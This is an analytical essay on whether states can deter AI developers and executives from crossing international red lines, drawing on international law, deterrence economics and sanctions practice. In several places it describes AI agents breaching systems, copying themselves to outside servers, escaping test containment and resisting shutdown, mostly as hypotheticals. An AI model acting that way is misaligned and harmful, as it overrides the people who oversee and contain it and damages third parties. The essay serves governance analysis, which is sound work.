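# Punishing AI developers and executives, instead of their governments, for crossing international red lines

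## Why punish the developer and not its government

An international red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a prohibition without exceptions that states have agreed on or that campaigners urge them to adopt. It may forbid certain uses of AI systems or certain behaviours by them. Governments have long enforced prohibitions against one another through protest, trade restrictions, the suspension of treaties and occasionally war. That experience carries over badly to AI because private companies train most of the leading models, and a company's model can do something that other states want to forbid without any official having ordered it. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal was roughly such a case. A government that wants to prevent another can threaten the home state, where the company has its seat and whose law it mainly answers to. Or it can threaten the developer,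 the company or institute that trains and controls the model, together with the people who run it.

### What red lines forbid, and how far states have got

The phrase "red lines" spread with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the appeal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. By July 2026 it had more than 300 signatories, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The organisers gave examples of red lines but endorsed no list of their own, leaving the drafting to scientists and diplomats.

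Some of the examples concern uses of AI, such as giving a system the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using one for mass surveillance. The offender will often be a government, which other governments can confront directly. The developer may even be defending the line. The organisers point to Anthropic, which in early 2026 refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Other examples concern the behaviour of AI systems. A system might copy or substantially improve itself without human authorisation, or its operators might be unable to switch it off immediately after losing control of it. The decisions that lead to a crossing (when a model or its developer does what a red line forbids) are then made inside a laboratory, so the case for punishing developers mostly concerns red lines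 on behaviour.

Any red line needs a definition that a court or a ministry could apply. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, self-replication can be given a clear technical definition because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since it is unclear whether, for example, a persuasive answer to a prompt would count. The post deals with testing before release, but the same difficulty applies to penalties and is probably more serious there, because a firm can hardly avoid an offence that nobody can define.

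The organisers of the Call hoped that states would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, work out a clearer set around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. States did take up the subject, but focused mostly on testing and sharing information. All 193 UN members had a seat at the July dialogue in Geneva, but some participants in an expert discussion two weeks later found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In September, 22 political leaders, including the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release,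 and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds. The statement contains no list of prohibitions and no penalty. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

In November, governments and seven companies backed a text from Paris on independent assessments and incident reporting, but the French presidency gave neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime for it, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended the same month with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributed this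 partly to a procedure that lets any single country block the rest. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On 1 December, EU ministers were still calling for the launch of a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The organisers' deadline was then a month away, and none of these meetings had produced an agreed list of prohibitions or a penalty for breaking one. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* had been sceptical from the start because the United States and China seemed unlikely to slow down to enact red lines.

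Narrower commitments exist. EU law bans certain uses of AI inside the Union, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But no red-lines treaty sets out what a government may do to a foreign developer whose model has attacked its health service or power grid. Under the organisers' plan, each government would write the agreed lines into domestic law and impose severe penalties within its own jurisdiction. This leaves open what other states may do if the government with jurisdiction over the developer declines to act.

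### Threatening a cost after the act

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to penalize whoever commits it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished it, around 1960, from deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Mandatory tests that keep a dangerous model off the market work by denial, while fines, frozen bank accounts and prison sentences work by punishment. Punishment deters only if the target believes that it will follow the act, that it will outweigh the gain, and that they can avoid it by not committing the act.

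The threat must also be directed at someone who can prevent the act. This condition is easy to overlook in threats between governments, because a government warned not to invade can simply not invade. But if the warning concerns a private laboratory's model, the government must first pass a law, find inspectors and overcome the resulting opposition from its own industry, and then the laboratory must change what it does. The threatening state can influence the laboratory's decision only through the government's.

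*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and even criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control." The objection has force, because the threat of prison for a developer gives its model no reason to behave differently, and after a real loss of control there may be no court left to impose a sentence. But penalties can influence people much earlier, when they decide whether to run an awkward test or how tightly to contain an agent. Penalties for those decisions, or for a small crossing that comes before a large one, could still change what developers do. The objection does show that punishment cannot replace checks before release, which the post recommends.

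### What a government answers for

Under international law, a state is not responsible for everything that happens on its territory. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001, and courts largely treat them as settled. Under these rules, a state commits a wrong only when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state if its officials or public bodies carry it out, if private persons act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The acts of a private company are not normally attributable to the state, although state ownership can complicate the matter and courts have used more than one test of control.

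The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied these ideas in 1980, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and, once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation, for the occupation itself.

When a crossing harms or threatens a state, the strongest lawful response available to it, short of force, is a countermeasure. This is a step that would ordinarily break the law, such as suspending a trade commitment, taken to make the wrongdoer comply. The Commission's articles allow countermeasures only against a state that is itself responsible for a wrong. The wronged state must normally ask for redress first, keep the measure proportionate and lift it once the other side complies, so even a lawful countermeasure is not strictly a punishment.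 If a private developer's model crosses a red line, and the home state neither ordered the act nor adopted it as its own, an affected state that suspends a treaty in reply may itself be breaking the law. It can still take unfriendly steps that were lawful anyway, such as recalling an ambassador, but few governments would change their technology policy in response.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

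The home state can still be held responsible for failing to prevent what it did not do itself, as in the Tehran case. Two older cases are the classic examples. In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, provided that clear and convincing evidence proves the injury, and it held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct. In *Corfu Channel*, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known of the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It declared that every state has an obligation not to knowingly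 allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The duty that has grown out of such cases, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable precautions. A state that takes them is not liable merely because harm occurred.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible, and hold that it has become a general principle of international law. Most experts accept that the chance of human extinction from AI is above zero, so they conclude from this principle and the right to life in human rights law that states must act to reduce that chance. If they are right, a government that does not regulate its AI laboratories may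 already be in breach of international law, even without a red-lines treaty.

The middle step is the doubtful one. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle covers, and it is hard to find a government in breach of a duty whose content is disputed. Their argument also concerns extinction, and a model's break-in at a foreign health service would fall far short of that. The affected state would probably have to rely on the more ordinary rule from *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel*.

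An affected state would have difficulty showing that a developer's government had breached its duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. In the United States, for example, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. As Tanner and colleagues note, the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The affected state could argue that Washington had the chance to learn of a model's dangers and chose not to act. Washington could reply that early access was a reasonable precaution. No agreed standard settles which is right. Governments do not even agree that the duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have said it does, while Britain and Israel have said state practice does not yet establish it.

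The affected state would also need a court that could hear its case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both sides consent, and neither the United States nor China, the likely defendants, accepts its jurisdiction in general. The two countries hold roughly 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues.

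Claims between governments are also slow. Farmers in Washington State complained about the smelter from the 1920s, and the final award came in 1941. Britain won its case against Albania within three years of the explosions but settled the question of money only in the 1990s. The scientific panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. By the time of a ruling on a model that crossed a red line, the developer would long since have replaced the model, and the managers who released it might have moved on.

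### The case for the developer as target, and the case against

The main reason to punish the developer is that it chose the precautions. It decided what to train, how to contain the system during tests and when to release it, and it knows more about the model than any ministry. Even so, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line. But a firm that releases a system it cannot vouch for has still chosen to release it, and a penalty can influence that choice.

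The developer also keeps much of the gain. In their forum post on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers complain that nothing stops a company from setting its own safety thresholds too high, or setting none, and that cautious firms lose ground as a result. A penalty on the company that cut corners takes back part of what it gained, whereas a tariff on its whole country also hurts its more careful competitors.

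Broad sanctions also harm the public. The UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s fell hardest on ordinary Iraqis, and that experience did much to turn governments towards sanctions on named people and firms. Broad sanctions on the United States or China over one laboratory's model would hurt very large numbers of people who had no say in it, including consumers in the country imposing them. Most countries could not credibly threaten such sanctions anyway.

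One objection to punishing the developer is that red lines, if states agree on them, will bind states, and companies don't sign treaties. A company can fairly object to punishment for conduct that its own country's law permitted or even encouraged. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the termination of contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so a developer may face pressure from home to loosen its rules and threats from abroad if it does. Punishing the firm doesn't change the government's policy, so the next firm faces the same incentives. The home state can also still be drawn into the dispute. If a freeze or a market ban breaks a promise that the affected state made to the home state in a trade or investment treaty, the affected state must find an exception in the treaty or show that the home state committed a wrong of its own, which reopens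 the argument about the home state's due diligence.

The other objection, a practical one, is that the affected state may lack reach, meaning the share of a firm's or a person's assets, sales, supplies and movements that it can affect. A laboratory with its staff, data centres and shareholders at home and few customers abroad can ignore much of what a foreign state does to punish it. The concentration of computing power makes threats against the two leading governments implausible, which favours targeting their companies, but it also means that those governments protect the companies and most of what they own.

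An affected state can reduce the unfairness of punishing a firm for what its home law allowed by making the conduct an offence under its own law in advance and pressing the firm's home state at the same time. Limits on the affected state's ability to enforce penalties against a foreign firm are harder to fix, and they vary so much between firms and instruments that they have to be judged case by case.

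The penalties a state can impose on a foreign AI developer or its executives depend partly on what the state controls. Any state with banks and borders can impose targeted sanctions, which freeze the assets of named firms and people and bar those people from entry. Trade blacklists such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List cut a firm off from goods and technology, above all chips in the case of an AI developer, so they suit a state that controls a bottleneck in supply. The United States has used both against makers of commercial spyware, the closest precedent so far for punishing a software company over what its product does abroad. A state or bloc with a large market can fine a developer or shut it out. Prosecutors can charge the company or its executives under national criminal law, though they may struggle to bring the defendants to court. An international crime or court for AI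 executives would need a treaty that states have not begun to negotiate.

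## How a threat of punishment changes what a developer does

A developer chooses how much to spend on preventing accidental crossings, including how long to test a model, how tightly to seal off the place where an agent runs, and how many people to assign to reading the logs. A threat of punishment can reduce accidents only by changing those choices.

### Precaution as a cost

Economists who study accidents treat precaution as one cost among others. Assume that a developer wants to keep its expected cost as low as possible, and that this cost is

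x + p(x) · q · L

Here x is what the developer spends on precaution in a year, and p(x) is the chance that the developer crosses a red line that year, which falls as x rises. If a crossing happens, q is the chance that a state traces it to the developer and punishes the developer. L is what the punishment costs the developer, which is the smaller of the penalty the state announces and the amount it can enforce. If a state announces a $20 billion fine but can seize or withhold only $2 billion, L is $2 billion.

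The developer has a reason to spend another dollar on precaution as long as that dollar lowers its expected penalty, p(x) · q · L, by more than a dollar. Here p(x) is the chance that it crosses a red line after spending x on precaution, q is the chance that it is punished for crossing, and L is the penalty. Because only the product of q and L matters, halving the chance of punishment weakens the threat exactly as much as halving the penalty.

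A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion has a 10% chance each year that one of its models crosses a red line if it does nothing extra. Spending $50 million lowers the chance to 4%. This reduction of six percentage points pays for itself only if 0.06 · q · L is more than $50 million, so q · L must exceed about $833 million.

Suppose that foreign states trace and punish half of all crossings, so that q is 0.5. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, would come to $1.2 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $36 million in expected fines but cost $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would skip it. If the firm stood to lose $10 billion in sales instead, the precaution would save it $300 million, six times what it costs. The firm's actual loss would be smaller, because it would no longer have to pay to serve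 the customers it lost. If it keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, L is $2 billion and the precaution saves $60 million, $10 million more than it costs.

Even a large penalty may not deter a firm if q, the probability of punishment, is low. At q = 0.1, L would have to exceed $8.3 billion, about a fifth of the firm's yearly sales, to deter it. Foreign governments may well punish that rarely, since evidence is hard to get and the home state may retaliate. Enforcement can also be weak at home. *Countering Capture* (Arlen 2022) argues that large American companies can use their political influence to weaken civil enforcement more easily than criminal enforcement. The heads of civil agencies control their agencies' cases directly, and the president and Congress influence who gets those jobs. The 94 local prosecutors' offices handle most criminal cases and usually need no approval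 from the political leadership in Washington.

Managers also act on their own estimate of q, which may differ from its true value. According to NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, would-be offenders largely underestimate the chance that the authorities will catch and punish them, though that research concerns street crime and may not apply to companies.

### Punishing only the careless

The example uses strict liability, meaning the developer pays after any crossing, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because due care frees the firm from liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

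The 3% fine, which was too small under strict liability, is just large enough under a negligence rule to make the $50 million worth spending. A developer that spends it faces no fine. One that doesn't faces a 10% chance of a crossing, a 50% chance of punishment if it crosses, and a fine of $1.2 billion. The expected fine is therefore $60 million.

A court can apply a negligence rule only if it can say what due care would have been, and states have not agreed on a standard of care for containing AI agents. A foreign court would also have to get the evidence from the developer's own files. Campaigners present red lines as prohibitions without exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with excusing a developer because it was careful. A law could keep the prohibition absolute but make the size of the penalty depend on the precautions the developer took.

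### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell wrote mainly about parties that are "judgment proof", meaning that they own less than they may come to owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. He also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build a plant that is not worth its risks, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

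An AI laboratory likewise decides whether to train and release a risky model, and how carefully to do so. Suppose a small laboratory with $300 million in assets had to choose whether to spend the $50 million on precautions in the earlier example. Even if punishment were certain and took everything it owned, the precautions would reduce its expected loss by only $18 million, so no fine could make the spending worthwhile. A rich company can put itself in a similar position by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns little.

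A state that can seize little of what developers own has this problem with even the richest of them. If a company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars but keeps only $300 million where the state can seize it, the state's fines can influence it no more than they would influence the small laboratory.

Shavell considers several remedies. A state can require a firm to hold a minimum level of assets before engaging in the activity, though this also excludes firms that would have paid for the risks they expected to cause. It can make parent companies or shareholders liable, which helps if they have assets and can control what the firm does. It can regulate safety directly, to the extent that the regulator knows what to require. And it can threaten people with prison, which may deter those who have little money to lose, although imprisonment is costly for society.

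Another remedy is compulsory liability insurance. The firm pays for its expected losses through the premium, so it will take up a dangerous activity only if the activity is worth that cost. If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and adjust the premium, the firm takes the right amount of care. If it cannot, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care at all. His electricity company, now with $200 million of its own and a compulsory policy for $1 billion, might skip extra inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own money were at stake. An insurer of AI developers could probably check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the staff took a worrying log entry seriously.

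### What else the formula leaves out

Precautions take time as well as money. Suppose that the precautions in the example also delay a release by a month, and that a rival's head start costs the developer $250 million in profit. The precautions then cost $300 million in total, and q · L must exceed $5 billion to justify them. A 50% chance of losing $10 billion makes q · L exactly $5 billion, so a threat that was six times as strong as necessary now only lets the developer break even by taking precautions. If the state can threaten the rivals with the same penalty, they too have a reason to slow down, and the delay costs the developer less. If the state can't reach the rivals, the threat puts the developer it can reach at a disadvantage.

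The threat also does nothing to deter a crossing so harmful that no court would be left to punish anyone, because q is then zero and so is the developer's expected punishment. Penalties for small crossings still help if the precautions they encourage, such as better containment, also prevent catastrophic crossings. A state has to require in advance any precaution that helps only against a catastrophe.

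The formula also treats the company as one person, although executives make its decisions and do not bear all of its losses. They may not even bear the penalties that a state aims at them. The law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company to reimburse an officer's legal costs and fines if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe that the conduct was unlawful. An accidental crossing will often meet these conditions. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers. Legislators can limit this protection, as the US Congress did when it forbade companies to pay the fines of officers who bribe foreign officials. A company cannot take on an executive's prison sentence or travel ban, but it can pay executives more to accept the risk.

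### Developers that would rather not know

A threat of punishment can also make a developer less willing to find out what its own models have done. Arlen developed the general argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and restated it in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012). Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them itself. Monitoring staff discourages offences by making it more likely that the authorities will catch an offender, but it also makes the company's own punishment more likely. If this added risk outweighs what the company gains from preventing offences, it does better by monitoring less.

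A threat of punishment can discourage an AI developer from reporting a crossing. Suppose its security team finds in the logs that an agent copied itself to an outside server for a few hours, and nobody else has noticed. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that a state will trace the crossing, and the fine would be $1.2 billion. The expected cost of silence is $240 million, while reporting would cost the full $1.2 billion. Managers who foresaw this might have preferred to keep fewer logs.

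Arlen points out that companies' own detection matters most when an offence causes no obvious harm, and less for something like a massive oil spill. A model that blacks out a city will be noticed even if its developer says nothing, but unauthorised copying may leave no trace outside the developer's own systems, so a state enforcing a red line on copying depends heavily on developers to report it.

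The standard reply is to reward disclosure. The company remains liable, but its penalty is cut enough that reporting and cooperating costs less than staying silent. In the example, silence costs $240 million, so the discount would have to be more than 80%.

The American sentencing guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, offered discounts for compliance programmes, self-reporting and cooperation. Arlen thinks the discounts were too small to offset the greater risk of punishment that came with these steps, and smallest for large firms whose managers had taken part in the crime. Crimes at publicly held firms lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This fits her view that the guidelines did little for detection, though other explanations are possible. Prosecutors later went further by declining to charge some companies that reported and cooperated.

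The US Justice Department extended that approach to all its corporate criminal cases in March 2026. A company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage can avoid prosecution, penalties and an outside monitor unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. If it cooperates but its disclosure does not count as voluntary, or if the case is too serious for that treatment, it will normally still get a 50–75% reduction in the penalty, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. For the developer with the copied agent, a 75% reduction would leave a fine of $300 million, so silence would still be cheaper unless the developer put the chance of discovery above 25%.

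Generous leniency weakens a developer's incentive to prevent a crossing, because it expects a small penalty if it reports one. With a fine of $1.2 billion and a 20% chance of discovery, a developer will report only if the penalty for doing so is at most about $240 million. At that level, a $50 million precaution reduces its expected penalty by only $14 million. A higher starting penalty can encourage both reporting and precaution. If a developer that stays silent risks losing $10 billion, its expected loss is $2 billion. With an 85% discount for reporting, it pays $1.5 billion, so it will report, and the precaution now reduces its expected penalty by $90 million. The scheme works only if the state can inflict the $10 billion loss.

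Arlen's argument and the reply to it both assume one government. A developer that reports a crossing to one state may be giving evidence to several, and leniency from one does not bind the others. So states that agree on a red line would also have to agree on how to treat developers that report their own crossings. Executives can also be an obstacle, because the Justice Department's policy covers only companies, and the people who decide whether to report may be the ones who risk prison. American antitrust law deals with this better. Since 1993 the Justice Department has promised immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, and has extended it to executives who cooperate. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels rose just after the change and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones.

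### Punishing people or punishing firms

In the simplest economic theory, it doesn't matter whether a state fines a company or its employee, because the two can shift the burden between them through pay. Pommey (2026) shows that this no longer holds when the employee cannot afford the fine, and that under some conditions the regulator should then impose the whole penalty on the firm. Prison changes this because the state can still imprison an employee who cannot pay. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, concludes that a state generally needs to hold both the individual and the company criminally liable.

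Penalties on managers and penalties on companies support each other. For example, a manager might lose a $3 million bonus if she delayed a release to improve containment. The delay would lower the chance of a crossing by six percentage points, and she thinks that a crossing would bring a one-in-four chance of a foreign court convicting and imprisoning her. Delaying therefore lowers her chance of prison by 1.5 percentage points, so prison would have to be as bad for her as losing $200 million to outweigh the bonus. Some people do dread prison that much, but a company that faces its own penalty can solve the problem far more cheaply by not tying the bonus to the release date. Coffee (2022) describes managers as both the group that corporate penalties deter least and the group best placed to change how a company behaves.

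Evidence on what deters corporate crime is limited. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies to compare laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Only the combinations consistently deterred offending by both individuals and companies. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and that effect did not appear in all types of study.

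*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier and longer review by the same group (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), reports average correlations for punitive sanctions, where a positive number means less offending and zero means no relation. The average was 0.029 across 11 estimates of individuals' offending and 0.083 across ten estimates of companies' offending, and neither was statistically significant. Combined measures had small but significant correlations of 0.096 for individuals and 0.114 for companies. These estimates come from studies that compared people or firms at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether a sanction reduced offending or whether both had some other cause. In the few comparisons the data allowed, studies with less rigorous designs found more deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller still.

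The slightly larger effect for companies doesn't show that punishing them works better than punishing individuals, because Simpson and colleagues sorted the studies by whether the researchers measured a person's or a company's offending, not by whom the state punished. The gap between 0.029 and 0.083 is also well within the margin of error. The two reviews support inspections and a mixture of measures more than either side of the argument about whom to punish.

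Cartels look like a better test, because some countries imprison managers for fixing prices and others only fine companies. But nobody has shown that prison for managers deters cartels better than fines on their companies. Average American fines on cartel members rose from $480,000 in the early 1990s to $44 million, yet cartels kept forming and some firms offended again. Some people take this as evidence that only prison will work. Jail time per cartel rose after the leniency programmes of 1978 and 1993, and the number of people jailed per cartel seems to have risen only after 2004, when Congress raised the maximum sentence from three years to ten. But these figures count punishments, and researchers cannot count the cartels that nobody detected or the ones that never formed. *Cartel Deterrence* points out that researchers would first have to settle which cartels the law should deter, and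 where one cartel ends and another begins. *Should Price Fixers Finally Go to Prison?* found that American courts seem less likely to imprison repeat offenders than others, the reverse of what deterrence would require, and that prison sentences in the EU are rare.

Even a clear result for cartels would apply only loosely to AI. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, small groups of employees with power over prices and output typically organise cartels. Those employees know what they are doing and can refuse. Someone who never joins a price-fixing agreement runs almost no risk of punishment for one, while a manager who pays for better containment still runs some risk of a crossing, 4% a year in the invented example. States could reduce this difference by also making it an offence to skip a required test. A manager would know when she was committing that offence, and the threat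 of punishment for it would not depend on whether the model went on to cross a red line.

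## Asset freezes and travel bans on named firms and people

A state can punish a foreign developer without a treaty, a trial or the home state's help by putting it on a sanctions list. Listing freezes the target's assets, bars listed people from entry, and usually forbids the listing state's own citizens and companies to deal with the target. The United States lists more people and firms than any other state. In 2026 it twice did so under a law against the theft of trade secrets, the second time over AI technology taken from Google.

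### From evidence file to frozen account

In the United States, the legal basis for a designation is usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and block foreign-owned property. The president then signs an executive order describing the conduct that justifies a listing. For example, Barack Obama's Executive Order 13694 of 2015 covers harmful cyber activity. Congress can also create a listing power, as it did in the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), known as PAIPA.

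Officials next compile an evidence file. Most US listings go through the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), whose staff work from company registers, bank records, intelligence and other agencies' investigations. Government lawyers check the file, but no judge does. Officials normally don't warn the target, since that would give it time to move its money.

OFAC then publishes the names. The entries in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) include Chinese and English names, aliases, street addresses and company registration numbers, which help a bank's software find the right customer. A US bank that finds a match must block the account and report it. The owner keeps legal title to the money but cannot spend it without a licence from OFAC.

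Banks do most of the enforcing. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, according to a Treasury announcement that HSToday reprinted, so a bank can be fined for an honest mistake. Many banks therefore refuse business that the law allows. After the United States listed Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive, in 2020, she told an interviewer that she kept piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her.

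### Subsidiaries and foreign banks

A freeze can also cover companies that are not on any sanctions list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, it extends to any entity in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. For example, if a listed developer owns 30% of a cloud company, the freeze covers that company if the developer's listed founder owns another 20%, but not if the founder owns only 19%.

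Suppliers can easily miss such a link. In October 2026 the American company Extreme Networks agreed to pay OFAC $1.53 million over nine apparent violations, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). It had exported goods to MMZA, a Russian missile manufacturer, between 2018 and 2022. OFAC did not list MMZA by name until 2022, but a listed state company owned most of it throughout that period. Extreme's compliance staff approved orders that named a different Russian firm as the end user, although several orders included MMZA's email addresses or its Moscow office address.

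The rule depends only on ownership. Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes while owning far less than half, so sanctioning such a founder would leave the company free to operate. The EU also considers whether the sanctioned person controls the company in other ways.

A US listing applies to Americans and to transactions that touch the United States, including many payments between foreigners, because banks settle most dollar payments through New York. Under secondary sanctions, a foreign bank or supplier that deals with a listed person can itself be listed or lose access to American banks, even if no American is involved. In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handled business for Russia's military industry, and some banks in Turkey and China soon began to refuse Russian payments.

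Few other states can make this threat, because it works only if foreign banks need the threatening state's currency or market. China has its own law for sanctioning foreigners and used it in December 2025 against American companies and individuals that sell arms to Taiwan. The law firm WilmerHale, in *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026), expected the effect to be largely symbolic. Some targets evade even American sanctions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes an industrial-scale evasion network through which Russia obtains technology for its war and North Korea launders stolen money.

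### Getting off the list

A listed person can petition OFAC for removal, arguing that the evidence is wrong or that circumstances have changed. They can also sue in federal court, but the court asks only whether the agency acted lawfully and had a reasonable basis. The government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

Some targets are later removed from sanctions lists. In April 2018 the United States listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and several of his companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal. The price of aluminium jumped, and OFAC repeatedly postponed the deadline for ending business with Rusal. In January 2019 it delisted Rusal after Deripaska had cut his stake in its parent company from about 70% to below 45%, though he stayed on the list. Listing an AI developer whose models run inside thousands of foreign businesses could cause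 similar disruption. Its customers would lobby for delay, and the listing government would probably have to give them time to switch.

### The UN, American and European routes

Sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council would have the widest reach, because every UN member must enforce them. But no UN sanctions regime covers cyberattacks or AI, so the Council would first have to create one by resolution, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A committee of all fifteen members then normally chooses the names by consensus, so any member can block a name. The United States and China are both permanent members, and neither is likely to let the Council sanction its leading developers.

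The U.S. administration can impose cyber sanctions on its own. It has often used them against private firms, such as Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that the Treasury listed in March 2025 together with its majority owner, Zhou Shuai. Since an amendment in June 2025, the order that authorises these sanctions has covered only foreign persons, so Washington can use it against a Chinese developer but not an American one.

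The EU created its cyber sanctions regime in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against six people and three organisations. Every listing needs the agreement of all 27 member governments. Under the regime's founding texts, listing a person or company does not attribute the cyberattack to a state. This approach would suit sanctions on AI developers well, since the EU could list a laboratory without accusing its home state. But the regime has no secondary sanctions, so a laboratory with little money or business in Europe would lose little.

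### Whether an accident would qualify

OFAC has no separate sanctions programme for AI, as Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) notes. To sanction a firm or person for crossing a red line, the US would have to use a programme designed for something else, most obviously Executive Order 13694.

The order covers cyber activity from abroad that threatens American security or the economy and that has "the purpose of or involve[s]" certain harms, such as disrupting a computer network. The words "or involve[s]" could cover accidents. If a Chinese laboratory's agent escaped from a test and disabled an American hospital's computers, nobody at the laboratory would have intended the harm, but the activity would still have involved it. The case would be weaker if the agent only copied the hospital's data, because the clause on stolen data requires commercial advantage or private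 financial gain. The order's usual targets are people accused of deliberate wrongdoing, so applying it to a laboratory's accident would be new. In November 2026, for example, the Treasury listed operators of scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar, according to Steptoe.

PAIPA comes closest to a negligence rule. It covers foreigners who "knowingly" engage in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, but defines "knowingly" to include cases where a person should have known. It could cover a foreign developer whose agent stole an American company's code if the developer had ignored warnings. The law applies only to trade secrets and expires in January 2030.

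The EU's rules allow sanctions on anyone who facilitates a cyberattack by omission, which might include a developer that left an agent badly contained. But according to their preamble, the rules target wilful attacks, and a developer would surely rely on this in court. Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached, has been able to sanction people over significant cyber incidents since 2021. It first used this power in January 2024, against a Russian it held responsible for stealing customer records from the health insurer Medibank.

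All of these laws require something like a break-in or a theft. They probably wouldn't cover a model that copied itself onto a server its developer had rented, or that resisted attempts to switch it off, though campaigners want red lines against both. An American president could fill the gap quickly with a new executive order, while the EU would need all its governments to agree on a new sanctions regime.

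### Operation Zero

PAIPA went unused for three years. By August 2023 the president had delegated no authority under it and had missed the deadline for the first report to Congress, according to Morgan Lewis' *An Initial Look at PAIPA’s Scope and Legal Risks* (2023).

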